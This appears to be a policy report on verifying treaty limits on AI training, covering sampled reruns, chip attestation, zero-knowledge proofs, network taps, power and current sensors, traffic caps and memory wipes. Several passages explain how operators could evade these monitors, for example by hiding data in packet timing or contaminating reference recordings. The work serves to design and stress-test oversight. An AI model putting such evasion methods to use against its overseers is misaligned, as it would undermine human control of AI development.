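Using a smaller share delays the model as much as it delays detection. At 100 checks a day, the verifier reaches 99 per cent within the first 2 per cent of the run in every row. Five checks a day would reach it about a third of the way through. If the run takes 100,000 steps and each segment is one step, 100 checks a day would occupy about 2,900 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the site.

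The calculation looks very favourable to the verifier, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The records account for all the work. If the operator leaves illicit work out of them, sampling will never find it.
- The operator commits to each record before it can know which segments the verifier will choose.
- Every illicit segment fails when the verifier reruns it. If only half would fail, the effective value of *p* is half as large.
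- Legitimate segments pass.
- The illicit share stays constant, and each choice is independent of the others. A verifier who never picks the same segment twice does slightly better than the formula suggests.
- The result of each check is available immediately. Any delay in committing records or rerunning them comes on top.

The third assumption can fail because a rerun shows that a record is arithmetically correct, but not that the declared chips produced it at the declared time. An operator could carry out a permitted run on hidden chips and submit its records while the declared chips trained something else. The verifier can make this harder by requiring each day's work to include a random value that it reveals only that morning, but it also needs independent evidence of what the declared chips were doing. A network tap on the cables between the declared chips could provide some of that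 evidence.

Hardware errors undermine the fourth assumption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one undetected error for every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run on 100,000 chips for 29 days would contain roughly 700 to 7,000 errors. If each spoiled one of 100,000 steps, 100 checks a day at a compliant site would find between one and seven mismatches, at least as many as a violator would cause by misusing 1 per cent of the site. The verifier would have to look at how the results differ, because a hardware error starts with a single wrong number, while an undeclared run replaces whole segments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a sophisticated violator could disguise deliberate changes as errors, though this would work better for small changes than for an entire hidden run.

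Researchers have tested sampling on real training, mostly as a check on companies that train models for customers. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider records each step of a fine-tuning run and seals the records at the end, before the auditor chooses what to rerun. In separate tests, the replay method exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights.

The auditor in ReplayAudit checks steps with unusual changes in loss or weights more often than other steps. In tests on a 1.5-billion-weight model, this shortened audits by 49 and 67 per cent compared with choosing steps uniformly, when the cheating consisted of altered learning rates. It lengthened audits by 38 per cent when the cheating consisted of skipped updates, because most of the skipped updates looked normal. A verifier facing a state that knows its methods should choose a large part of its sample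 purely at random.

ReplayAudit gives no warning in its published form because the provider seals the records only after the last step. *OVIG* (2026) likewise has a committee rerun random intervals after training. But the operator could use the same technique to seal records every day. *SciCheck* (2026) comes closer to this by having the trainer commit to its records at the end of each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The trainer then keeps segments chosen using a random value that didn't exist when it committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, and deletes the rest, which greatly reduces storage. A frontier developer would need a shorter interval than an epoch, since a large pretraining run may go through most of its data only once.

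### Evidence signed by the hardware

Hardware attestation lets a verifier check what software is running without rerunning any of the training. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 already support confidential computing, which uses a trusted execution environment. The verifier compares a signed hash of the software with a list of approved programs. An unapproved program, or a chip that stops sending reports, would be a warning sign within minutes of the start of a run.

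The signed report identifies the software, so its value as evidence depends on what that software does. An ordinary training program has the same hash whether it trains a permitted model or a forbidden one. The parties would need an approved program that also counted operations and committed to the data and weights.

The owner's physical access to the chips is still the more serious weakness. Srivastava and colleagues note that customers lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, since the attacker can then sign false reports. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, current confidential computing also lacks the interface and speed to hash all the data passing between chips inside a server.

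Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for hardware that could withstand attacks by its owner. A guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip in an enclosure that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. The processor would keep verifiable records of what the chip had done. It could also enforce rules on what the chip does next, for example by stopping a run that passes an agreed limit. Recomputation methods cannot do this, because they rely on people to act on a mismatch.

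Rival states would first have to trust the device. *Part III* of a series of reports on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers several ways to build this trust. States could jointly examine an existing design, or develop a new one together and justify every choice, which would make it hard to hide a backdoor. They could also fit the device with two guarantee processors, one from each side, and have it lock if the processors' outputs differed. Even then, each side might worry that the other had built in a way to shut down the chips of its rival.

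Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. By the formula used for training segments, this gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 95 per cent chance if there are 3,000. Random testing therefore works fairly well against a large forbidden run, which requires many compromised chips. But extracting a finished model might take only one compromised device, which random testing would almost certainly miss. FlexHEGs are therefore better suited to preventing a forbidden run than to preventing someone from extracting the model's weights.

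The original flexHEG proposal, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expresses confidence that some variant is technically feasible but warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips of this kind to take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install. Chips already in use would remain outside the system unless owners retrofitted or retired them.

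### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are still very slow to produce for training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, a low-compute method that changes only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Running the step without proving it is about a thousand times faster.

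Part of the reason is that proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips use rounded numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one such step on a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on one GPU only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving how well a checkpoint performs instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model, however long the training lasted. This might help enforce a limit on capabilities during training, but it doesn't show how much computation produced the checkpoint, and a trainer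 could submit a weaker checkpoint than its best one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to cover frontier pretraining itself by combining proofs with random sampling:

1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of a private specification of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights. It also states limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The operator performs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. It can't prepare the step in advance, because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick.
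3. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. The auditor challenges a step. The operator reruns it on its own chips and proves, for randomly selected numbers, that they agree with the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is correct.
5. Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP. If the total passes the declared limit, the operator can no longer produce a valid proof.

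Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed for the proofs. Earlier estimates put the computation for proving training at about 500,000 times that of the training itself, mostly because they assumed proofs of every operation. The auditor instead samples 4,605 numbers from each set of results. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing all the errors is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If one in a thousand is wrong, the auditor still has a 99 per cent chance of finding an error, but at one in ten thousand the chance drops to 37 per cent.

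For a model the size of Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights), the estimated cost to the operator is 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget, mostly for making the computation exactly repeatable. A proof of one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000, while a check on a single operation would take about 20 seconds. On a $100 million run, an auditor could combine thousands of small checks with proofs of ten complete steps for about $326,000. These times are short enough for the auditor to issue challenges throughout a run of several weeks.

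Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, but they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which calculates how to correct each weight. No one has demonstrated this in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Engineers also have to work out how the bytes on a network cable correspond to the numbers in the computation.

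The design covers dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Many leading models use a mixture of experts, so even a successful first version would miss a large part of frontier training. The cost estimates are much less certain than the measurements behind them, because the repeatability tests used eight GPUs and a model about one-sixtieth the size of the one in the estimate.

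### How the methods compare

| Method | Earliest sign of a mismatch | Cost | What the verifier relies on | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and inspections (Shavit) | Up to a month after the run in the worked example, or possibly the same day if chips report remotely | Short pauses, storage and inspectors | Honest firmware, visible signs of tampering and a test for false transcripts | None, design only |
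| Proof-of-Training-Data | Shortly after the next checkpoint | From 1.3% of training compute | Access to data and weights, and no new kind of forgery | 1 billion weights |
| Controlled rounding | After the next commitment | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long | At least one honest auditor with access to the model | 117 million weights |
| Fixed-order operations, with Verde to settle disputes | After the next commitment | 67% more time for a 1-billion-weight model on an A100, plus a second run | At least one honest trainer | 1.61 billion weights, a whole pretraining run (OPEN-1B) |
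| Sealed records and random reruns (ReplayAudit) | After the run as published, or daily if the operator sealed records daily | Rerunning the chosen segments | Complete records and access to the model | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
| Confidential computing | Minutes | Some loss of speed | The chip maker, and keys that nobody has extracted | Available on chips such as the H100 |
| FlexHEGs | Immediate, and the chip could refuse to continue | Extra hardware on every chip | A jointly trusted design, enclosure and factory | None, proposal only |
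| Zero-knowledge proof of a fine-tuning step | Minutes after the step | About 1,000 times the step | Cryptography | 13 billion weights |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs | Seconds to hours after a challenge | An estimated 2–10% of the training budget | Cryptography and trustworthy network taps | Not built |

Daily commitments with random reruns look like the most practical choice for the next few years. They use existing chips, and their main components have worked separately on models of more than a billion weights. With a day to collect the records and another to rerun the samples, a verifier could have evidence on the second or third day. That is early in a 29-day run, but about when a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a million chips would finish. For runs that short, the verifier would need to collect commitments every hour or use hardware that blocks unapproved training.

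Reinforcement learning is a common weak point because the model generates training data as it goes. Shavit's proposal to commit to all the data beforehand therefore fails, and the seed in Proof-of-Training-Data has the same problem because it depends on a dataset that is complete at the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest having the operator commit to the random seeds it uses for generating attempts, so that anyone with the right checkpoint could regenerate them. They recommend starting with tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a fixed rule can score the answers and the auditor doesn't have to verify a second model used as the grader.

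This requires generation to be as repeatable as training. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the same model can give different answers to the same prompt depending on the type and number of GPUs and how many requests they process together. The paper's software produced identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU for linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. A verifier would need identical results from the rest of the model too. One different token early in an attempt can change everything the model writes afterwards, so an honest operator's records could fail the check.

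## Monitoring from outside the chips

A rerun can confirm that an operator's record is correct, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else. To find unrecorded work, a verifier needs evidence that doesn't pass through the operator's chips or software. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data over cables, and every operation uses electricity, so the verifier can attach its own devices to the cables and the power supply.

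These devices are the network taps and analog sensors in Baker and colleagues' six-layer scheme. They are more useful together because a violator would have to make both the traffic and the power trace look innocent at the same time. A verifier could also cap the traffic between chips, which would slow a prohibited run even if no one detected it.

### Tapping the network

An AI data centre has a frontend network, which carries users' prompts, the model's answers and administrators' commands, and a backend network, which connects the chips to one another and to storage. The backend carries far more data. Naci Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (a research note updated in April 2026) that frontend taps would add less than 0.01 per cent to the upfront cost of a data centre, and backend taps 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion site, that is less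 than $1 million for the frontend and $20 million to $150 million for the backend. Backend taps would probably have to capture random samples instead of all the traffic.

The simplest tap is an optical splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it. But short connections inside a rack often use copper, and a copper tap has to read the signal electronically and send it on again. Cankaya expects that no one could start manufacturing such taps for at least a year.

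Much of the other equipment already exists. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and record its trading traffic. But the exchange can trust its own devices, while rival states would suspect each other's. A dishonest operator could also hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture the traffic and remove these hiding places without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. The most advanced working device of this kind that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University. Nobody has yet built one with its logic fixed in hardware, which would be harder to tamper with.

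### One record from the cable to the verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, describes a complete verification system built on taps. The system uses no chip that both sides would have to trust. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Instead, the two sides jointly inspect only simple components such as splitters, and each relies on its own computers for the rest.

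The paper follows a single request from a customer through the system:

1. The customer's question enters a monitored group of servers over a frontend cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, mixed with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the data in batches without interpreting it. It adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
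3. The hashes leave over a fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same ones. Each side stores them and notes when they arrived.
4. The prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has not leaked anything in their place.
5. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which states what each range of hashes represents.
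6. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated room inside the prover's data centre.
7. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
8. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a small cluster in the room. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the request and runs the model again.
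9. Software on each cluster judges whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
10. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room and both sides receive it. It can be as short as a list of the hashes that belong to forbidden work.

The question, the answer and the weights never leave the data centre. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the prover may have lied or used the wrong settings, or a machine may have failed. They also investigate if the three clusters disagree, and no verdict leaves the room. Each deliberate disagreement could leak one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance how many disagreements to tolerate.

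The clusters need fast chips to run large models, but fast chips are too complex for anyone to guarantee that they haven't been sabotaged. Each party would therefore pair a fast machine with a simple one that it trusts. The simple machine sends the fast one the inputs but not the answer that the prover claimed, so a sabotaged fast machine can't fake a match.

The system depends on the servers having no other way to communicate. An operator could try to send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya argues that the verifier needn't block these channels completely if shielding and jamming can keep them to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, sending a two-terabyte set of weights would take about 500 years. Guards and cameras would watch for extra cables and for people carrying out drives.

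### How often audits would have to run

The taps capture evidence continuously, but nobody learns what it contains until an audit. This is an advantage for most rules, because the verifier can return to old records with better software. Audits have to be frequent, however, to give warning of a training run.

In the earlier example of a 20-day response, everything after the data arrived took 13 days. If those 13 days stay the same and each audit is certain to find a run in progress, the audits can be this far apart:

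| Run | First usable checkpoint | Longest gap between audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips | Day 231 | 218 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 1 million chips | Day 23 | 10 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 1.5 million chips | Day 15 | 2 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 million chips | Day 2 | No gap is short enough |

Daily audits would therefore cover all but the shortest of these runs, provided that each audit included enough random samples.

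Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room, and Cankaya calculates how many GPUs daily audits would need with existing proofs. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving a model with 13 billion weights, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance. These figures apply to serving customers, where each request is a small, separate computation.

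Some violations would show up without an audit. If the operator disconnected a tap, the hashes would stop arriving. A tap that also reported the volume of traffic could reveal a surge. But a violator who kept the traffic looking normal could continue until the next audit. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that even a few days could be too long if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, because the violator might finish training or copy the weights before anyone acted.

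### Why checks on inference come first

In a reply on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the forum version of the working paper, Cankaya calls verifying inference and verifying training "different beasts". He suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

Training is harder to monitor from outside the chips than inference because of how the chips divide the work. In inference, a group of a few hundred chips can hold a complete model and answer questions on its own, so the verifier can tap the traffic in and out of each group and look only at prompts, answers and files. A large training run spreads over the whole cluster, and the groups must constantly exchange updates, so the verifier has to either draw one boundary around the entire cluster or tap the backend network, which carries an enormous volume of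 data. Training across several data centres is even harder to monitor. Cankaya proposes sampling the fibres between sites at random, so that the operator can't predict which one the verifier is watching, but expects very large single sites to make such training mostly unnecessary.

Where the verifier draws the boundary also affects how early it can be warned. If there are taps around each small group, a forbidden run that spans many groups sends unexplained traffic past them from its first steps. That traffic would stay inside a single boundary around the whole cluster, so taps there might carry nothing unusual until somebody copies the weights out.

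An inference check can give early warning of training at a site where training isn't allowed. If an agreement allowed training only at a few named sites, inference checks everywhere else could catch a forbidden run as it began. The named sites would be the weak point, because the interim audits examine finished models, which the operator already has by then.

One reader of the forum version doubted that operators could make all their software repeatable enough for reruns. After Cankaya pointed out that popular inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, the reader conceded the point for inference but not for training. Another reader wanted to begin with cruder signals that cloud providers already collect. A verdict of "potentially training" would then be enough to trigger an inspection, without proof. Physical sensors could provide such a warning without relying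 on the operator's software.

### What power use reveals about the amount of work

The power that a chip draws is roughly

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead.

A meter on the power supply measures only the total power draw, and the operator controls most of the factors that determine it. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and the chip's voltage.

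Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit could legitimately take between 1 and 1.4 joules. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 140 joules. If the operator does the declared work with 100 joules, it can use the other 40 for undeclared work. At half a joule per undeclared unit, that is enough for 80 units, as long as the chips have time to do them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a general version of this limit and measured its quantities on Nvidia A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. It is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity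 without using more energy than the declared work could explain.

The limit becomes much tighter when the verifier has other evidence. If it can rerun the declared work under the conditions it observed, it can estimate much more accurately how much energy that work should have used. Under the strictest assumptions, the hidden share fell to 0.059. If these shares held at a site with a million of the example's chips, 0.41 of its peak capacity could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, while 0.059 would need about 20 days. A power meter is therefore a poor check on total computation unless it is combined with reruns, which make it a fairly good one. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier cannot confirm with a meter.

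### Recognising declared work from its electric current

The supply current also varies from moment to moment, in patterns that differ between kinds of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained a classifier on examples of training, inference and non-AI work. According to Kimpson, it identified the type of work with 97 per cent accuracy on model families that were not in those examples. Detection fell to 48–88 per cent against one disguise that was also missing from the examples, but a second test, which looked for individual weight updates, raised it to at least 98 per cent.

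A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, and a violator may invent a disguise that nobody has recorded. In November 2026, Kimpson tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier records only the work the operator has declared and later treats anything that looks different as suspicious.

The experiment used one Nvidia H200 GPU. A coil clamped around its supply cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second, over 62 runs totalling 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its pattern, leaving out the overall size of the current. An algorithm then scored how unusual each window was compared with the declared work. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

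Kimpson also hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference, running both at once or lowering the chip's power limit. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training windows with each method, although it had never been given an example of training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds.

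The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time. It raised none in the half-hour or so of generating answers, which is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. At one alarm per 8.8 hours, a site with a separate sensor on each of 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips departing from their declared work together, as they would in a large training run. Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

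The pattern for generating answers stayed stable over the five days of recording. Across all five runs, the monitor flagged 5 of 850 windows, each at the start of a run. But the verifier needs recordings from several days to build the reference, because with one built from a few minutes on one day, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Idle time varied more, and the monitor flagged 0.1 per cent of it on the test day and 9 per cent on the following day.

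The method depends heavily on the quality of its reference recordings. One set is used to train the algorithm to recognise declared work, and another is used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle period, so a verifier would notice the mistake immediately. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A verifier would then have no reason to suspect that the monitor had stopped working.

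An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes the recordings used to set the threshold. Ninety seconds of training in 28 minutes of these recordings was enough to hide one of the disguised runs. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording, and should later test the monitor with known training that closely resembles declared work. Testing with obvious training is not enough, because the monitor could still catch that while missing disguised training.

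An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The best-hidden training scored barely above the alarm threshold. The model in the experiment had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and Kimpson did not try disguises designed to defeat this monitor. A state that knew the method could experiment on its own chips until the current during prohibited training looked like that of declared work.

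Even so, a response within seconds could make up for slow audits. If many sensors in one part of a data centre raised alarms together, the verifier could immediately challenge the hashes from those servers instead of waiting for the next random sample. The taps would then help the verifier determine what work the servers had been doing.

### Capping the traffic between chips

When developers train a large model, they usually run many copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips and with its own share of the data. After every step, the groups must combine their corrections to the weights so that all the copies stay the same. Copies that only answer questions have no corrections to combine, so each can receive prompts and send back text independently of the others.

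Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much more bandwidth a group of chips needs for training than for inference, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. One full set of corrections to the weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so a group that sends and receives a set every ten seconds needs more than 250 gigabytes per second. That is well over 100,000 times what a group of 72 chips needs to serve customers. Newer training methods that communicate less reduce this difference, but the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried was still easy to tell from inference.

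A verifier can use the difference to raise an alarm when traffic is too high, or it can cap the traffic with a device that holds data back so that the flow never exceeds a set rate, which is a form of traffic shaping. At one megabyte per second, a group of chips would need 23 days to send a single two-terabyte set of corrections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think reasonable caps would slow training by a factor of roughly 100. A run that normally takes 29 days on a million chips would then take about eight years, so even infrequent audits could catch it in time.

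The prototype used four A100 GPUs on two servers. Training a language model with 8 billion weights sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the proposed cap of one megabyte per second, peaking at about 0.7 megabytes. A cap would therefore need to suit each site's normal work.

Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the cap. The verifier could allow occasional bursts, or pass each model through a server it trusts, which would check the model before sending it on. The prototype measured traffic only every 15 seconds. A violator could have sent short bursts between measurements, so the prototype also raised an alarm when total traffic passed 2 gigabytes in an hour.

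Caps are cheap and reveal very little, because the verifier only needs to know how much data moved. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a few engineers could install a basic version within weeks. But this version is software running on the operator's machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". A treaty would need a separate device that the operator could not reprogram or bypass with another cable. A related prototype by Amodo is closer to this. It limits traffic for each tray of chips using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors.

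Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for caps on traffic between groups of chips, because most of it is inference and needs little of that traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left open whether caps would slow it enough to matter. Caps also don't restrict training that fits inside one group of chips, and they can't be used at sites where an agreement permits large training runs.

### How Plan A would combine these methods

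The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, and says it isn't a prediction.

Under Plan A, most data centres would be refitted so they could run models but not train them. Workers would remove the backend connections between racks of chips and cap the frontend connections. Taps and reruns would check that the data leaving each rack came from approved programs.

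Periodic memory wipes would add another obstacle by erasing any training progress stored on the chips. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces of it back within a deadline. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would lack some of those pieces and couldn't return them in time. After the wipe, the operator reloads an approved model. If the cap had let out only part of the training progress before the wipe, the violator would have to redo much of the work.

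Wipes must be frequent to be useful, but they interrupt normal service. Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a whole group of servers takes tens of minutes, while clearing solid-state drives takes hours. In a first test by Amodo, wiping a rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, mostly in spare areas of the drives that ordinary software can't reach. Keeping drives out of the racks would avoid most of that problem.

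Plan A needs declarations and refits covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Friedman's critical newsletter post *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman also reports that, by the plan's own assessment of verification, many essential systems do not yet exist. The project's list of further work for *Plan A* describes the equipment for inference-only sites as partly in progress.

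Friedman also objects to calling such a system "trustless", because the two governments would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and whoever settles disputes. The objection is fair, but Cankaya's design does reduce how much each side has to take on trust, because a government that can check every hash leaving its data centre doesn't need to trust the other side's tap.

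### What existed by December 2026

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance through the six layers, but that some of the technology still had to be built or stress-tested. Engineers have since started building the two layers outside the chips, mostly on a very small scale.

| Method | Layer | Most advanced work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend taps with recomputation | Network taps | Amodo's pilot on one rack of H200s, under construction | An isolated audit room that rival states would accept |
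| Backend taps | Network taps | Research on splitting optical signals at full speed | Volume of data, and copper cables |
| Traffic caps | Could share the taps' position on the network | Four A100s, and a separate Amodo prototype | Protection from the operator, and reinforcement learning |
| Memory wipes | Supports taps and caps | First test on server hardware | Time, and spare areas of drives |
| Total power use | Analog sensors | Measurements on A100s | Weak without reruns |
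| Current patterns | Analog sensors | 23.4 hours on one H200 | Large clusters, and disguises made for the monitor |

Amodo also supplied the H200s for both studies of current patterns, so much of the evidence comes from one company's equipment. Amodo and Lucid Computing both develop verification technology and would benefit if governments adopted it. Lucid's testbed has some protection against this conflict of interest, because the government-funded team that attacks the methods also controls the test plan. The testbed uses racks of H100 servers, which are closer to a real data centre than a single GPU. The two companies' joint account describes the projects but gives no results from the pilot or the testbed.

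The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that bandwidth limits, memory wipes and accurate recomputation might take about a year to put in place. After two years of work, governments might also have more robust security features built into the chips. The post does not extend these estimates to an agreement that begins while AI systems are already producing new algorithms quickly, since those algorithms might need less of the traffic and memory that the measures restrict.

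## From an alarm to a finding

An alarm shows that a measurement or a rerun did not match what the operator declared, but it doesn't show why. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A failed check looks much the same whether the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Operators can also make honest mistakes in their declarations.

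| Cause | Typical pattern | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | One chip or server, often starting with a single wrong number | Repeat the work on another chip and see if the mismatch disappears |
| Software error | Every machine with the same version, starting with an update | Run the old and new versions on the same test data |
| Wrong declaration | Reruns agree with one another but not with the record | Rerun with the corrected settings |
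| Cheating | No permitted settings reproduce the record, and power use or traffic may also look wrong | Open more records from the same chips and hours |

An operator could abuse the test for a wrong declaration by trying different settings until one happened to fit. The verifier should therefore accept a correction only if it matches records the operator committed before the alarm, such as a configuration file or a log of replaced chips.

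Mistaking a violation for a malfunction, or a malfunction for a violation, would damage an agreement. The risk of detection deters a cheat less if it can pass off violations as malfunctions, and the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every software bug as deliberate. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Cankaya proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, in which the prover discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. The stages are not specified, partly because they are a political matter.

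### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 units, each a group of servers, and tests every unit once an hour. When a unit is doing permitted work, the test wrongly raises an alarm one time in 10,000. Then

false alarms per day = 1,000 units × 24 tests × 1/10,000 = 2.4.

That makes 876 false alarms a year even if nobody cheats. The verifier can remove most of them by applying a second test to each flagged unit, if the two tests fail for different reasons.

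| Follow-up test | False alarms that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 a day |
| Wrong 1 time in 100, independently of the original test | One every 42 days |
| Wrong 1 time in 10,000, independently | One every 11 years |
| Wrong 1 time in 10,000, but a tenth of false alarms have a cause that fools both tests | One every 4 days |

Repeating the same test on the same server is a weak check, because a faulty sensor or an outdated reference recording would cause the same error again. Rerunning committed records after an alarm from a current sensor would be a better check, since the two methods share little equipment.

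Requiring both tests to agree also means missing more real violations. If each test catches 95 per cent of illicit hours, both catch about 90 per cent of them. This matters little with hourly testing, because a run missed in one hour is tested again in the next.

Even two good tests leave a lot of doubt when violations are rare. Suppose a prohibited run happens at these sites once a decade. Over ten years, the original test would raise 8,760 false alarms. The best follow-up test in the table would reduce that to about 0.9, so an alarm confirmed by the follow-up would still be about as likely to be false as real.

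A large run would provide further evidence by setting off many units at once. In the example, five or more units would raise false alarms in the same hour by chance only about once in 1,500 years. But a faulty software update could easily cause that many false alarms at once, so the verifier would still have to ask what had changed.

### Hiding violations among ordinary faults

The parties could agree on a monthly budget for alarms, like the one for disagreements in Cankaya's audit room, and investigate any month that exceeded it, even if each alarm had a plausible innocent explanation. In the example, the budget could be 98, because the original test should raise about 72 false alarms in 30 days and the number would exceed 98 by chance in less than one month in 500.

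A violator would then have roughly 26 alarms a month to spare. If the monitor caught nine in ten illicit hours, the violator could use about 29 of the month's 720,000 unit-hours. With a disguise that fooled the monitor 99 per cent of the time, it could use about 2,600, or 0.36 per cent of the site's capacity. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on that share of a site with a million of the chips from the earlier examples would take more than two years.

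A violator who needs a lot of computing power therefore gains little by blaming malfunctions, as long as the verifier counts them. Setting the budget for faults requires knowing their normal rate, which the parties would have to measure in trials. An operator planning to cheat later could use unreliable equipment in those trials to get a larger budget.

### How quickly treaty inspectors can get in

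The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable for investigating a suspicion. Under its *Article IX*, a state that receives a request for clarification has up to ten days to answer. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, with or without asking for clarification first. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

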